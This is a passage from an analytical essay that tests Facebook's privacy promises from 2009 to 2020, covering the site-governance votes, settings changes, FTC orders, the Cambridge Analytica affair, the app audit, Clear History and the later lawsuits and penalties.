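| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | About 60 million | About 270 million | About 300 million |
| Share preferring the existing rules | About 25% | 87% | 88% |
| What Facebook did | Adopted its new rules | Adopted its new rules | Adopted its new rules |

The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that turnout in the 2009 vote was about a hundredth of what the rule required, but that most voters supported the new terms and Facebook said it would waive the threshold and accept the result. In 2012 most voters opposed the changes, and Facebook applied the threshold. Its written rules allowed both decisions, but under them users could approve a change and had almost no chance of blocking one.

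Low turnout doesn't show that users were indifferent to privacy. The Los Angeles Times reporter found the old and new terms so similar that working out the differences took an hour of "eye-strain". Julius Harper, who co-founded a protest group against the February terms, told Ortutay that many users did not know about the vote. Researchers quoted in IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* had already called the vote "democracy theatre", meant to ward off criticism.

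After the 2009 vote, Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, wrote in a blog post that the company would consider lowering the threshold, but it never lowered it. Schrage (2012) confirmed in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the process had not changed. He also said that Facebook had received more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made dozens of substantive changes in response. Commenting therefore probably gave users more influence than voting did.

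In November 2012 Facebook proposed to end the votes. Schrage (2012) argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* that triggering votes by the number of comments had rewarded quantity over quality. Facebook would keep a seven-day comment period and add webcasts and a page for questions to its chief privacy officer. That December, 88% of voters opposed the package that included this proposal.

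Facebook had a reasonable argument for not following these results. Fewer than one user in a thousand had voted, and people who object to a change are more likely to vote than people who don't mind it. But Facebook had chosen the turnout threshold, and it kept that threshold after turnout in the first vote fell far short of it.

### The settings change of December 2009

None of the three votes concerned the change that got Facebook into the most trouble with regulators. In December 2009 Facebook (2009) asked its 350 million users to review their privacy settings and announced that they could now choose an audience for each post. EFF, which had long advocated this feature, praised it. Facebook also abolished its regional networks. Some had grown to millions of members, so sharing with "your network" could mean sharing with most of a country's users.

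Each user had to go through a series of screens and choose between their old settings and the ones Facebook recommended. Facebook preselected its recommendations for users who had never changed a setting. EFF reported that these would share status messages and wall posts with everyone on the internet, whereas the old default had shared them only with the user's friends and networks. Any of these users who clicked through without reading would therefore make their future posts public.

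Facebook classed other information as "publicly available" whatever the user chose. This included each user's name, profile picture, gender, current city, networks, friend list and Pages (the organizations, brands and celebrities they followed). According to the complaint in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, Facebook overrode the choices of about 586,000 users who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile, and about 2.5 million who could be found in searches but had hidden their profile picture in the results.

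Facebook replied that the overwhelming majority of users already showed this information to everyone. Its spokesman Barry Schnitt added, in The Independent's *Facebook privacy revamp draws fire*, that users could leave their city and gender blank. The company also defended removing the option to block friends' apps, saying few people had used it. EFF objected that Facebook made this argument while admitting that its settings were hard to find. Even a small share of Facebook's 350 million users was a lot of people, and they had deliberately chosen to block those apps.

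In April 2010 Facebook told users to turn their interests, education, work history and hometown into public links, and deleted the information if they declined. It also launched "instant personalization", which gave partner sites such as the music service Pandora access to users' public information unless they opted out.

### Simpler controls, two days later

Zuckerberg responded on 24 May with an article in The Washington Post. He wrote that users had found the controls too complex and promised much simpler ones within weeks, along with an easy way to turn off third-party services. Complexity was part of the complaint, but EFF and others had mainly objected that Facebook had taken controls away.

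Facebook began releasing new controls two days later, and they went beyond what he had promised. According to its press release, as Facebook issued it on 26 May:

- One control set the audience for everything a user posted, including old posts.
- Making all of one's information private took fewer than 15 settings, down from nearly 50.
- Users could again restrict who saw their friend list and Pages.
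- Users could again block all apps and outside websites from their information.
- New products would follow the audience that a user had already chosen with the simple control.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had organized petitions against the earlier changes. In *Facebook Addresses Several Privacy Problems*, Conley (2010) wrote for the ACLU that Facebook deserved "a lot of credit". EFF called the new changes "pretty good, though more is needed".

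Both also said the changes were incomplete. Much of the information made public in April stayed public until the user changed the setting, and instant personalization remained opt-out. Users could only block all apps or none, so anyone who wanted to play one Scrabble game had to leave some of their information open to every app their friends installed. EFF was also disappointed that Facebook had forced users through a pop-up screen when it removed the controls but did not use one when it restored them.

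Zuckerberg said that the overhaul of Facebook's privacy model was complete. In a post quoted in *Facebook reveals ‘simplified’ user controls* (Bicheno, 2010), he wrote that if users found the changes helpful, the company planned to keep the framework "for a long time". Facebook overhauled the settings again in 2011. Some of the new controls were probably improvements, such as an easier way to choose who would see a post, but Zuckerberg had told users that they would not need to worry about changes.

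### Do more settings help?

Facebook answered the protests of 2006, 2007 and 2010 with new settings. How well this works depends partly on whether people know what their settings are.

In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) compared what 195 users expected their privacy settings to be with what they were. A browser extension read 18 settings from each person's account, and the researchers asked what the person expected each one to be before showing the real setting. Every participant was wrong about at least one setting, and many were wrong about several, often by assuming they had more privacy than they did. On average they were neutral about their settings, but they trusted Facebook less after seeing them.

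The finding that everyone was wrong at least once is less striking than it sounds. A quite well-informed user, with a 90% chance of being right about each of the 18 settings independently of the others, would still get at least one wrong 85% of the time (1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85).

A 2011 study of 200 users by Liu and colleagues, which Lowens and colleagues cite, provides stronger evidence. Privacy settings matched users' expectations only 37% of the time, and when they didn't, they almost always exposed content to more people than the user expected. The two studies covered different settings, so comparing them can't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk, but more than a decade of redesigns clearly did not remove it.

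Controls that do nothing can also make people feel better. In *The illusion of control* (2018), researchers gave people an experimental social media feed, sometimes with settings for choosing what it showed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves. The experiment tested feed settings, so it is only indirect evidence about privacy, although users may find a broken privacy setting even harder to notice.

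Facebook had a commercial reason to want users to feel in control. "Unless you feel in control, then you won't be comfortable sharing", Zuckerberg wrote in his May 2010 post, and the service would then be less useful. He was arguing for better controls, and controls that work can make people comfortable, but a company that depends on sharing gains from that comfort even if the controls do little. I therefore think the defaults are a better measure of a privacy reform than the number of settings. The 2010 reform was much weaker by that measure because, as Conley pointed out, much of the information it let users hide had been private by default a year earlier.

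### The two promises under the four tests

| | A vote on policy changes | Simpler privacy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered? | Yes | Yes, within days |
| Worked? | No vote stopped a change | Partly |
| Lasted? | No, Facebook ended it in December 2012 | Partly, since Facebook redesigned the settings in 2011 |
| Could an outsider check? | Yes, outside auditors checked the counts | Only what other users could see |

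Facebook had never said how long users would keep the vote, and it followed its own procedure to end the system. It therefore kept the exact terms of its promise while giving users very little.

### The FTC's complaint

Users couldn't see what Facebook sent to apps and advertisers, but the FTC could investigate. The privacy group EPIC and several other organizations complained to the agency on 17 December 2009, according to EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement*. On 29 November 2011 the FTC announced a settlement and an eight-count complaint, which its staff explained in a plain-language summary.

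| Count | What Facebook told users | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Profile settings | They could limit their information to friends, or friends of friends | Apps that their friends used could also get it |
| 2. December 2009 changes | The changes gave them "more control" and let them keep their old settings | Facebook overrode some old settings without adequately telling them |
| 3. The same changes | They could keep certain information private | Facebook made information it had already collected public without their informed consent |
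| 4. Apps | An app would get only the information it needed | A television quiz could get a user's relationship status and the web address of every photo |
| 5. Advertisers | Facebook did not share their information with advertisers | Advertisers often received the user ID of a person who clicked on an ad |
| 6. Verified Apps | Facebook had checked these apps in a detailed review | It had checked their security no more than that of other apps, though developers paid up to $375 for the badge |
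| 7. Deleted accounts | Nobody could see their photos and videos after they left | Anyone with the web address of a photo or video still could |
| 8. European data | Facebook followed the Safe Harbor privacy principles for data moved from Europe to the United States | It often broke the principles on notice and choice |

Counts 2 and 3 concern the same events. The FTC called the poor explanation deceptive in Count 2 and the retroactive change unfair in Count 3. The unfairness charge meant that a company should have asked users first even if it did not intend to mislead anyone.

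The fifth count bears on one of the principles in Zuckerberg's May 2010 Washington Post article, that Facebook did not give advertisers access to people's personal information. The FTC alleged that Facebook passed user IDs to advertisers from at least September 2008 until 26 May 2010, two days after the article appeared. With an ID, an advertiser could find the person's profile and real name. Facebook said advertisers had received the IDs inadvertently, in the web addresses that browsers pass on when someone clicks a link, and that it had fixed the fault that month.

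Facebook settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. In *Our Commitment to the Facebook Community*, Zuckerberg (2011) wrote that the company had made "a bunch of mistakes", and named Beacon and "poor execution" of the 2009 change. He also thought that a few prominent mistakes had overshadowed a good record, and listed some of the more than 20 privacy tools and resources that Facebook had announced in 18 months. He appointed two chief privacy officers, one for policy and one for products. Although Facebook admitted mistakes to its users, in the settlement it "expressly denies" the FTC's allegations that it broke the law.

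*Mark Zuckerberg is sorry ... again and again* (Segall, 2011) cites a count by the technology blog All Things D, which classed 10 of Zuckerberg's 25 posts on the company blog as explanations or apologies.

### The 2012 consent order

The FTC made the settlement final on 27 July 2012. Unlike Zuckerberg's earlier promises, this one was legally binding. The order included no fine for past conduct, but each future violation could cost up to $16,000. It had five main requirements:

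1. Facebook must not misrepresent how it protects people's information, including what it gives to apps and how much control users have.
2. Before sharing private information with third parties in a way that goes materially beyond a user's settings, it must tell the user clearly, outside the privacy policy, and get their express consent.
3. It must make information inaccessible to third parties within 30 days after a user deletes it or deletes their account, with some exceptions, such as copies posted by other users.
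4. It must run a privacy program that identifies risks in new and existing products and tests the safeguards against them.
5. It must hire an outside professional to assess that program every two years for 20 years.

The second requirement did not oblige Facebook to get a user's consent when another user who was allowed to see the information started the sharing, as long as the sharing did not materially exceed the first user's settings. This left room for argument about what information a friend could share with an app.

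FTC Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch voted against the order. He argued that the FTC should not accept a settlement in which Facebook denied all the allegations, and he doubted that the order clearly covered deception by apps. He cited a news-reading app that let users limit the visibility of their activity to "only me". This setting hid their reading from friends' Facebook feeds, but other people using the app could still see it. The majority replied that the order would make Facebook liable when an app's conduct contradicted what Facebook itself had told users. Rosch's concern was slightly different, because in his example the misleading statement might come from the app rather than from Facebook.

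### How the assessments worked

Facebook chose the assessor, who needed at least three years of experience in privacy and data protection, and an FTC official had to approve the choice. The first assessment covered the first 180 days of the order, and each later one covered two years. In every report the assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and kind, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that people's information was protected.

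This was a real improvement on the Beacon storage promise, which no outsider could check. The FTC could reject an assessor, demand any report within ten days and inspect the documents behind it, which Facebook had to keep for three years. But the terms had several weaknesses:

- Facebook selected and hired the assessor. An assessor who hoped for more work from the company had a reason to be lenient.
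- The assessments covered only the privacy program. The order did not require an assessor to check whether Facebook's statements to users were true, or whether it had obtained their consent before sharing their information, although the FTC's complaint had been largely about misleading statements.
- The standard was loose. "Reasonable assurance" left a lot to judgment, and the order did not say how much testing an assessor had to do.
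- Only the first report went to the FTC automatically. Facebook kept the later ones and handed them over if the FTC asked.

Zuckerberg and most of the commissioners called these reviews "audits", which suggests something stricter than the order required. The reviews' value depended heavily on how closely the FTC read them and how often it asked for more. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating the order.

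In June 2012, when Facebook announced that it would review its voting system, Schrage named the FTC settlement and its "regular audits" as part of a "new layer of accountability". The FTC had far more power over Facebook than the voters had. But the order gave users no right to see the assessments it required, while anyone could read the result of a vote.

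## The Cambridge Analytica apology of 2018

The 2012 consent order left unclear how much of a person's information a friend could give to an app. At the time, a friend could share a great deal. The FTC had complained in 2011 that an app could read parts of the profiles of its users' friends, even if those friends had never installed it.

One quiz app used this access to collect data on tens of millions of people for Cambridge Analytica, a firm that targeted political advertising. When newspapers reported the details in March 2018, Zuckerberg apologized and made several promises, most of them specific enough to check.

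### From a quiz to 87 million people

Cambridge Analytica belonged to a British group of companies called SCL, not to the University of Cambridge. But researchers at the university had found that an algorithm could predict people's personalities from the Facebook pages they "liked", and the firm wanted such predictions for American voters. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the university, agreed to supply them through a company of his own. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019) describes the operation:

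1. Kogan already had a Facebook app for his academic research. In June 2014 he signed a contract with SCL and converted the app to the new purpose.
2. That summer a survey company recruited American Facebook users and paid them a few dollars each to take a personality quiz and let the app read their profiles. Half of them refused at first. The app then assured people that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it took their Facebook user IDs.
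3. The app collected the birthdates, locations and likes of 250,000 to 270,000 quiz-takers. It collected the same information, with names, from 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 friends for each person who took the quiz.
4. Kogan worked out which likes went with which quiz answers. He used the pattern to predict the personalities of the friends, who had answered no questions.
5. He matched the scores to voter records, first in 11 states and later in the other 39, and sent the results to Cambridge Analytica.

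By the end of May 2015 he had handed over data on about 30 million Americans, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2019).

The first press reports in 2018 put the number of people affected at 50 million, and Facebook soon raised it to "up to 87 million". TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* quotes the company as explaining that it did not know exactly what the app had passed on, so it counted everyone who had installed the app and everyone whose data a friend might have shared with it. About 70.5 million of the 87 million lived in the United States. The total is therefore an upper limit on how many people's data Cambridge Analytica could have received. The SEC estimated that the firm did receive the data of 30 million Americans.

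### The 2014 promise

Facebook had already promised in April 2014 to stop apps from collecting data about a user's friends unless those friends had also authorized the app. The limit applied to new apps immediately, but developers of existing apps had a year to comply.

Kogan's app counted as an existing one, and the FTC alleged that this made him "an appealing partner" for Cambridge Analytica. He signed his contract about five weeks after Facebook's announcement, so Facebook had already decided that apps should not have the friends' data he took for Cambridge Analytica. Some delay was reasonable, because an overnight change would have broken apps that people used. But Facebook tied the exemption to an app's registration date, so an academic app could keep it after becoming commercial.

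Zuckerberg's first statement in 2018, which Quartz printed in full, dated the quiz to 2013 and the reform to 2014 but did not mention the extra year. A reader would naturally conclude that Kogan had collected the data before Facebook acted. Zuckerberg was right that an app like Kogan's could no longer get so much data. The reform was real, but it took effect too late, and the FTC later alleged that Facebook had also made exceptions for some developers.

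### What Facebook knew from December 2015

On 11 December 2015, The Guardian reported on Kogan's work for Cambridge Analytica. A Facebook spokesperson told the newspaper that the company would take "swift action" against firms that misused people's information, including banning them and making them destroy the data.

According to the SEC's complaint, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica both confirmed within days that he had passed on personality scores. Facebook concluded that he had broken its rules, banned his app and told both of them to delete the data. Cambridge Analytica said it had done so. Six months later, Kogan certified in a settlement with Facebook that he had deleted everything, but disclosed that he had given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays and likes as well as scores. The firm did not certify its own deletion until April 2017.

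Facebook was now relying on Cambridge Analytica's word, much as Beacon's users had to rely on Facebook's word about what happened to data on its servers. Facebook had the power to demand more, but it did not hire a firm to examine Cambridge Analytica's systems until March 2018. It also let Cambridge Analytica keep advertising until then, although a Facebook employee had described the company as "sketchy (to say the least)" and some advertising staff knew in 2016 that it was naming audiences by personality trait.

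Facebook did not tell the users. More than 30 employees, including senior managers, knew that Kogan had broken the rules, but the company kept warning investors that developers might misuse data without disclosing that one had. In 2017 it told reporters that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, which the SEC called false. Facebook paid $100 million to settle the case, according to the SEC. Its managers may have believed the certificates and considered the matter closed. That would help explain why they did not tell users, but not why the company made the statement to reporters.

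It is less clear what Zuckerberg himself knew. Senators asked him in writing when he learned of the original breach and when he learned that the data might still exist. Facebook's reply, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2018), said he learned in March 2018 that the data might still exist, but did not say when he learned of the breach.

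### Five days of silence, then an apology

Facebook acknowledged the affair publicly on 16 March 2018, as newspapers prepared to publish new reports, but its first response was defensive. According to a University of Washington article, its deputy general counsel, Paul Grewal, wrote on 17 March that calling the affair a data breach was "completely false" because everyone involved had given their consent. He was right that nobody had broken into Facebook's systems, but the quiz-takers had agreed on the basis of a false assurance, and their friends' only "consent" was a privacy setting that allowed the sharing.

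Zuckerberg said nothing in public for five days, while Facebook lost about $50 billion in market value. In a statement on 21 March, he called the affair a "breach of trust" and wrote that if Facebook could not protect people's data, it did not deserve to serve them. Quartz pointed out that he had not apologized.

Zuckerberg apologized in interviews with five news organizations. "I'm really sorry that this happened", he told CNN (quoted in Tufekci, 2018, *Why Zuckerberg's 14-Year Apology Tour Hasn't Fixed Facebook*). Tufekci observed that he gave no interview to the Guardian and Observer reporters who had broken the story. On 25 March he took out full-page newspaper advertisements saying that Facebook was investigating other apps and expected to find more offenders.

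On 10 April Zuckerberg apologized to the Senate, and the next day to the House of Representatives. His apology was now much broader, covering fake news, foreign interference in elections and hate speech as well as privacy. In the House hearing transcript, he says, "It was my mistake, and I am sorry" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Facebook*, 2018).

That week, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, described a cycle in which reporters expose a problem, the company apologizes, Congress holds a hearing, "and then nothing happens". By contrast, Don Graham, a former publisher of The Washington Post and an early mentor of Zuckerberg's, wrote that if Zuckerberg said Facebook would do something, it would do it or at least try as hard as it could. CJR's *The Mark Zuckerberg Congressional Apology Tour rolls on* (2018) includes Graham's defense but is otherwise skeptical,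 and notes that Zuckerberg's Senate testimony was not under oath.

Between March and May, Facebook made five promises that allow a test of these predictions:

- It would investigate every app that had had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 change, and audit any that looked suspicious.
- It would tell everyone whose data Cambridge Analytica might have received, and everyone affected by any other app that misused data.
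- It would give developers less data.
- It would put its privacy settings in one place.
- It would build a tool called Clear History, with which users could remove the data that other websites and apps sent to Facebook.

### The app audit

Zuckerberg told senators that he expected to investigate "tens of thousands of apps", according to CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018). He had promised to ban any developer who misused personal data or refused an audit. But on a press call that month, he conceded that Facebook would not find every bad use of data, as AdExchanger reported.

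The first results came in May, when *An Update on Our App Investigation and Audit* (Archibong, 2018) reported that Facebook had investigated thousands of apps and suspended around 200. Facebook told the Senate that the suspended apps came from a handful of developers, including Kogan, and that many were test versions the public had never used.

The totals were much larger by September 2019, when *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (Archibong, 2019) reported that hundreds of people had worked on the investigation and that Facebook had "addressed" millions of apps and suspended tens of thousands. Facebook had sued Rankwave, a South Korean analytics company, for failing to cooperate. It had banned the quiz app myPersonality, which had shared data with only limited protection and refused an audit. It also planned to review every active app with more than basic access once a year.

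The investigation was large, and Facebook did far more than the "nothing" that Pallone had predicted. Still, the number of suspensions is a poor measure of how much abuse there was. Archibong explained that the suspended apps belonged to about 400 developers, that many had never gone live, and that Facebook had suspended many because the developer did not answer its questions. It had banned apps "in a few cases". He did not say how many suspicious apps had received the full audits that Zuckerberg had promised.

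He also wrote that Facebook had confirmed no cases of misuse beyond those it had already announced. There may have been few others, but the investigation started three years after existing apps had lost access to friends' data, and developers could have copied what they had elsewhere. Questioning them was also unreliable, since Kogan's first account in 2015 had left out most of what he had handed over. Archibong described the work as "by no means finished", and only Facebook could see how thorough it was.

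Facebook did no better with Cambridge Analytica itself. Zuckerberg told the House that Facebook was working with governments on a full audit of the firm, to make sure the firm got rid of any remaining data. The British data-protection regulator asked Facebook to pause the audit during its own investigation, and Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. In July 2019 the FTC alleged that some people or organizations still had the data or models built from it. That December the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users, and said the bankrupt company did not contest the finding.

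### Notices, developer access and settings

Facebook delivered the next three promises much faster, since it could do so by changing its own product.

From 9 April, Facebook put a link at the top of each user's News Feed to a list of the apps they used, with an easy way to remove them. It also told people if Cambridge Analytica might have received their data. People got these notices more than two years after Facebook learned of the transfer, too late for those who might have wanted to know before the 2016 election. Even then, Facebook could tell them only that their data "may have been" shared.

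*An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018), published on 4 April, listed nine changes to data access, many of which took effect that day. Apps could no longer see an event's guest list or a group's member list, or ask for a user's religion, politics or relationship status. Facebook also switched off a feature for finding people by phone number or email address, after concluding that outsiders had probably used it to collect the public profiles of most users.

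Under another change, an app without Facebook's approval could get only a user's name, profile photo and email address. The 2014 rules had also allowed the friend list and the rest of the public profile, so the change was smaller than it sounded. Apps could still ask for posts and other private data if they passed a review and signed a contract. In March 2022 Facebook edited its 2018 announcement to clarify that apps it had approved for use in a group could read all the posts there, but could see who wrote them only if those people agreed.

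Tufekci argued that keeping data inside Facebook was "no sacrifice", because Facebook charges advertisers for using that data to reach people. She was probably right that this promise cost Facebook less than a promise to collect less data would have. But it was still worth having, because the changes addressed the fault that had caused the scandal, although they could not affect data that developers had already copied.

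Facebook also moved its privacy controls from nearly 20 screens into one menu. Tufekci noted that Zuckerberg had promised simpler controls eight years earlier. In January 2020 Facebook began prompting nearly 2 billion people to review their settings, and the prompt should have reached many who would never have opened the menu. Neither step made the default settings more protective, and the 2025 study of users' expectations found that people were still often wrong about what their settings were.

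### Clear History

Egan, Facebook's chief privacy officer, announced a tool called Clear History on 1 May 2018 and wrote that it would take "a few months to build" (*Getting Feedback on New Tools to Protect People's Privacy*, 2018). Facebook released it as Off-Facebook Activity in Ireland, South Korea and Spain in August 2019, and in the rest of the world on 28 January 2020, almost 21 months after the announcement. Zuckerberg explained that Facebook had needed to rebuild some of its systems (*Starting the Decade by Giving You More Control Over Your Privacy*, 2020).

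Facebook faced a real engineering problem in deleting this data. Engineers at the company wrote in an article that most of it was stored in enormous tables arranged by day, not by person, and that single rows could not easily be deleted. They therefore left the rows in place and made them harder to link to a person.

Suppose Ana buys shoes from an online shop that reports its sales to Facebook. Facebook records the purchase under a code, 7F3, and keeps a separate record showing that 7F3 is Ana. When Ana clears her activity, Facebook deletes the second record within 48 hours and gives her a new code. The record of the shoes remains, but Facebook can no longer look up who bought them. If Ana also disconnects her future activity, Facebook changes her code every day.

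| What the tool does | What it does not do |
|---|---|
| Shows which businesses sent Facebook data about the user | Show data sent while the user was logged out on that device |
| Breaks the link between past data and the account | Delete the data |
| Breaks the link for future data, if the user chooses this | Stop businesses from sending it, or Facebook from receiving it |
| Stops Facebook from using the disconnected data to target ads at the user | Stop Facebook from using it to measure how well ads work |

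Facebook also made exceptions for investigations of fraud and security threats and kept a disguised record of app logins so people would not lose their accounts on other services.

Whether the finished tool was what Facebook had promised depends on the announcement. Zuckerberg had described "a simple control to clear your browsing history on Facebook", and clearing the history in a web browser deletes it. Egan had written that users could "delete this information from your account", but she explained in the next paragraph that Facebook would remove identifying information so that the history was no longer associated with the account. The tool largely matched her explanation, but not what most people would have understood by "Clear History", a name Facebook dropped.

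Critics disagreed about the tool's value. Justin Brookman, whom Facebook had consulted, called it "a major step in the right direction" in Consumer Reports' *Facebook's Clear History Tools Won't Actually Delete Your Data*, but said that people should be able to delete the data and stop Facebook from collecting it. EFF called it a good step and said other advertising companies should copy it, but pointed out that users still could not opt out of Custom Audiences, which lets advertisers target people they already have data on. A writer for Fortune (2020) called the tool "virtually ineffective". This seems too harsh, since no comparable company showed users the data it received from others in this way, and anyone who used the tool did stop Facebook from using that data to target their ads.

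The more serious weakness was that users had to find the tool themselves. Casey Oppenheim, co-founder of the privacy company Disconnect, told Consumer Reports that Facebook had changed nothing by default and that most people would not search their settings. Facebook replied that it had always described the tool as an optional control.

Later evidence supported Oppenheim's prediction. *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* (Arias-Cabarcos, Khalili and Strufe, 2022) surveyed 100 British Facebook users in April 2021 and found that 85% had never heard of the tool. After looking at their own data in it, participants felt less comfortable with Facebook's data collection and said they were more likely to protect themselves. The sample was small and recruited from a website for paid online tasks, and the study measured intentions rather than behaviour. But it suggests that the tool informed people well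 when somebody sent them to it.

Other companies continued to send Facebook data about its users after the apology. More than 2,000 volunteers later gave their Facebook data to Consumer Reports, and on average 2,230 companies had sent Facebook information about each of them, according to the organization's *New Report*.

### The promises under the four tests

| Promise | Delivered? | Worked? | Lasted? | Could an outsider check? |
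|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop apps taking friends' data (2014) | Yes, but a year later for existing apps | Too late to stop Kogan | Disputed by the FTC | Developers could check their own access |
| Investigate and audit apps | Partly, and unfinished in September 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Notify people about Cambridge Analytica | Yes, from April 2018 | Partly, over two years late | Not applicable | Users could see their own notice |
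| Give developers less data | Yes, mostly within weeks | Probably, for new data | At least until late 2019, when Facebook reported further limits | Developers could check their own access |
| Put privacy settings in one place | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Yes |
| Clear History | Yes, over a year late and under another name | Only for the few who used it | At least until April 2021 | Users could see the list, but not the disconnection |

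Graham's prediction was more accurate than Pallone's, since Facebook acted on every promise. It did best on problems it could solve by changing what outside developers received, and worst when it had to find out what had already happened to people's data. Clear History left Facebook's own data collection almost unchanged.

### The lawsuits

American users sued Facebook for sharing their data with developers without consent. Meta agreed to settle for $725 million in December 2022, and a federal appeals court upheld the settlement in February 2025, according to *Ninth Circuit Upholds Historic $725 Million Settlement* (2025) by BFA, a law firm that represented the users. BFA called it the largest recovery ever in a data-privacy class action. Unlike the Beacon settlement, it paid the users themselves.

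In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $459.3 million to 46 states and two territories to settle their claims over Cambridge Analytica, as part of a much larger settlement about harm to children. Kint (2026) pointed out in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* that these states also gave up any future claims based on still-unknown facts about the affair.

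A far larger sum followed on 21 October. dpa-AFX's *Meta soll Milliarden wegen Cambridge Analytica zahlen* (2026) reported from Santa Fe, New Mexico, that Meta was to pay a $25 billion penalty over the scandal. The A.V. Club's *Meta settles multi-billion-dollar lawsuit for harming, deceiving users* called the same payment a settlement. The difference matters because a company can appeal against a penalty but has already agreed to a settlement.

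Meta's shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors on the company's behalf. They argued that the directors had failed to stop repeated privacy violations and had overpaid the FTC in a $5 billion settlement in 2019 to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. Claims Journal (2025) reported that they wanted at least $7 billion in damages.

The trial opened in Delaware on 16 July 2025 and ended after one day of testimony, when the parties settled for $190 million. The court approved the deal in April 2026. Insurers, rather than the directors, will pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The deal also requires changes to board policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. Zuckerberg did not have to testify, and the court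 did not rule on whether the directors had paid the FTC to protect him.

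## The five billion dollar penalty and the second federal order

The 2012 consent order was Facebook's first privacy promise that a regulator could punish it for breaking. On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had started breaking the order within months. If the threat of punishment makes Facebook more likely to keep its promises, this case should show some sign of it.

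### What the FTC alleged in 2019

The main allegation, much like the first count of the 2011 complaint, was that a friend's apps could collect information a user had limited to friends. Facebook added a warning about this to its central privacy page in May 2012. The FTC alleged that Facebook removed the warning four months after the first order became final and kept sharing the data.

Facebook then launched two tools, Privacy Shortcuts and Privacy Checkup, which it claimed would help people manage who saw their information. Users who picked the strictest options still shared data with apps their friends used, unless they found a separate page of app settings and opted out there.

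Facebook's 2014 promise to end this access should have taken full effect by April 2015. According to the FTC, some developers kept their access until at least June 2018, two months after Zuckerberg apologized to Congress for the Cambridge Analytica affair.

The FTC made three other main allegations:

- **Developers.** Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them data. When it caught them breaking its rules, its response often depended on how much money they brought in. Internal documents described a spending threshold, according to Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. Apps that spent more than this on advertising could go on collecting excessive data, and Facebook would cut off those that spent less.
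- **Facial recognition.** In April 2018 Facebook told users that it would recognize their faces "if you have it turned on". For tens of millions of them, the setting was on by default.
- **Phone numbers.** Facebook asked people for their phone numbers to help secure their accounts, without disclosing that it also used the numbers for advertising. This allegation was a new one under the general law against deception, so it did not depend on the 2012 order.

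Facebook settled without admitting any of this, and no court ruled on it.

During these events, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy program under the 2012 order. Chopra took this as a sign that private assessors may lack the right incentives. The narrow scope of the assessments probably mattered too.

### The size of the penalty

According to the FTC, the penalty was almost 20 times larger than any earlier one for a privacy or data-security violation. It equaled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* pointed out that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. Investors had presumably feared something worse.

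Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, thought the penalty should be compared with what Facebook gained by breaking the law, rather than with its revenue or past fines, because a penalty deters only if it exceeds those gains. When the FTC fined Google $22.5 million in 2012, it estimated Google's gains at $4 million, so the fine was more than five times as large. At that ratio, a $5 billion penalty would correspond to gains of about $0.9 billion. Chopra believed that Facebook had gained far more, because access to friends' data attracted developers just as the company was trying to establish itself on mobile phones. He gave no estimate, but he was right that the majority had not cited one either.

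FTC staff defended the size of the $5 billion penalty in an agency blog post. They wrote that the agency probably could not have won more in court, because judges tend to compare a penalty with those in earlier cases.

That prediction looks weaker now. Smalley (2026) reported in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* that a judge had ordered Meta to pay the state a $25 billion penalty. A jury had found 43 million violations of state law, each carrying a fine of up to $5,000. One state therefore won in court five times what the FTC had accepted in a settlement for the whole country. The comparison is not entirely fair to the FTC, which would have sued under a different law and without seven more years of evidence and public anger. But the federal maximum was much higher, at $42,530 per violation.

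### The second order

The settlement also replaced the terms of the 2012 order with stricter ones that run for 20 years. Federal judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC issued the new order four days later. The table lists the new order's main parts and Chopra's objections to them.

| Part | What the order requires | Chopra's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Board privacy committee | Independent directors receive briefings on privacy risks, and no Facebook officer or employee may join them | It can't veto a management decision |
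| Compliance officers | They run the privacy program, and only the committee can remove them | They have no targets, such as collecting less data |
| Zuckerberg's certifications | He certifies every quarter that the privacy program complies, and every year that the company does | He certifies procedures, and that he knows of no material breach |
| Product reviews | Facebook reviews every new or changed product before launch and records the risks | Facebook decides how much risk is acceptable |
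| Outside assessor | It does its own testing, reports every two years and meets the committee every quarter | It has no standard for what counts as effective |

The new terms fixed some flaws in the old assessments. The assessor could no longer rely mainly on what managers told it, Facebook was barred from misleading it, and the FTC could have it removed.

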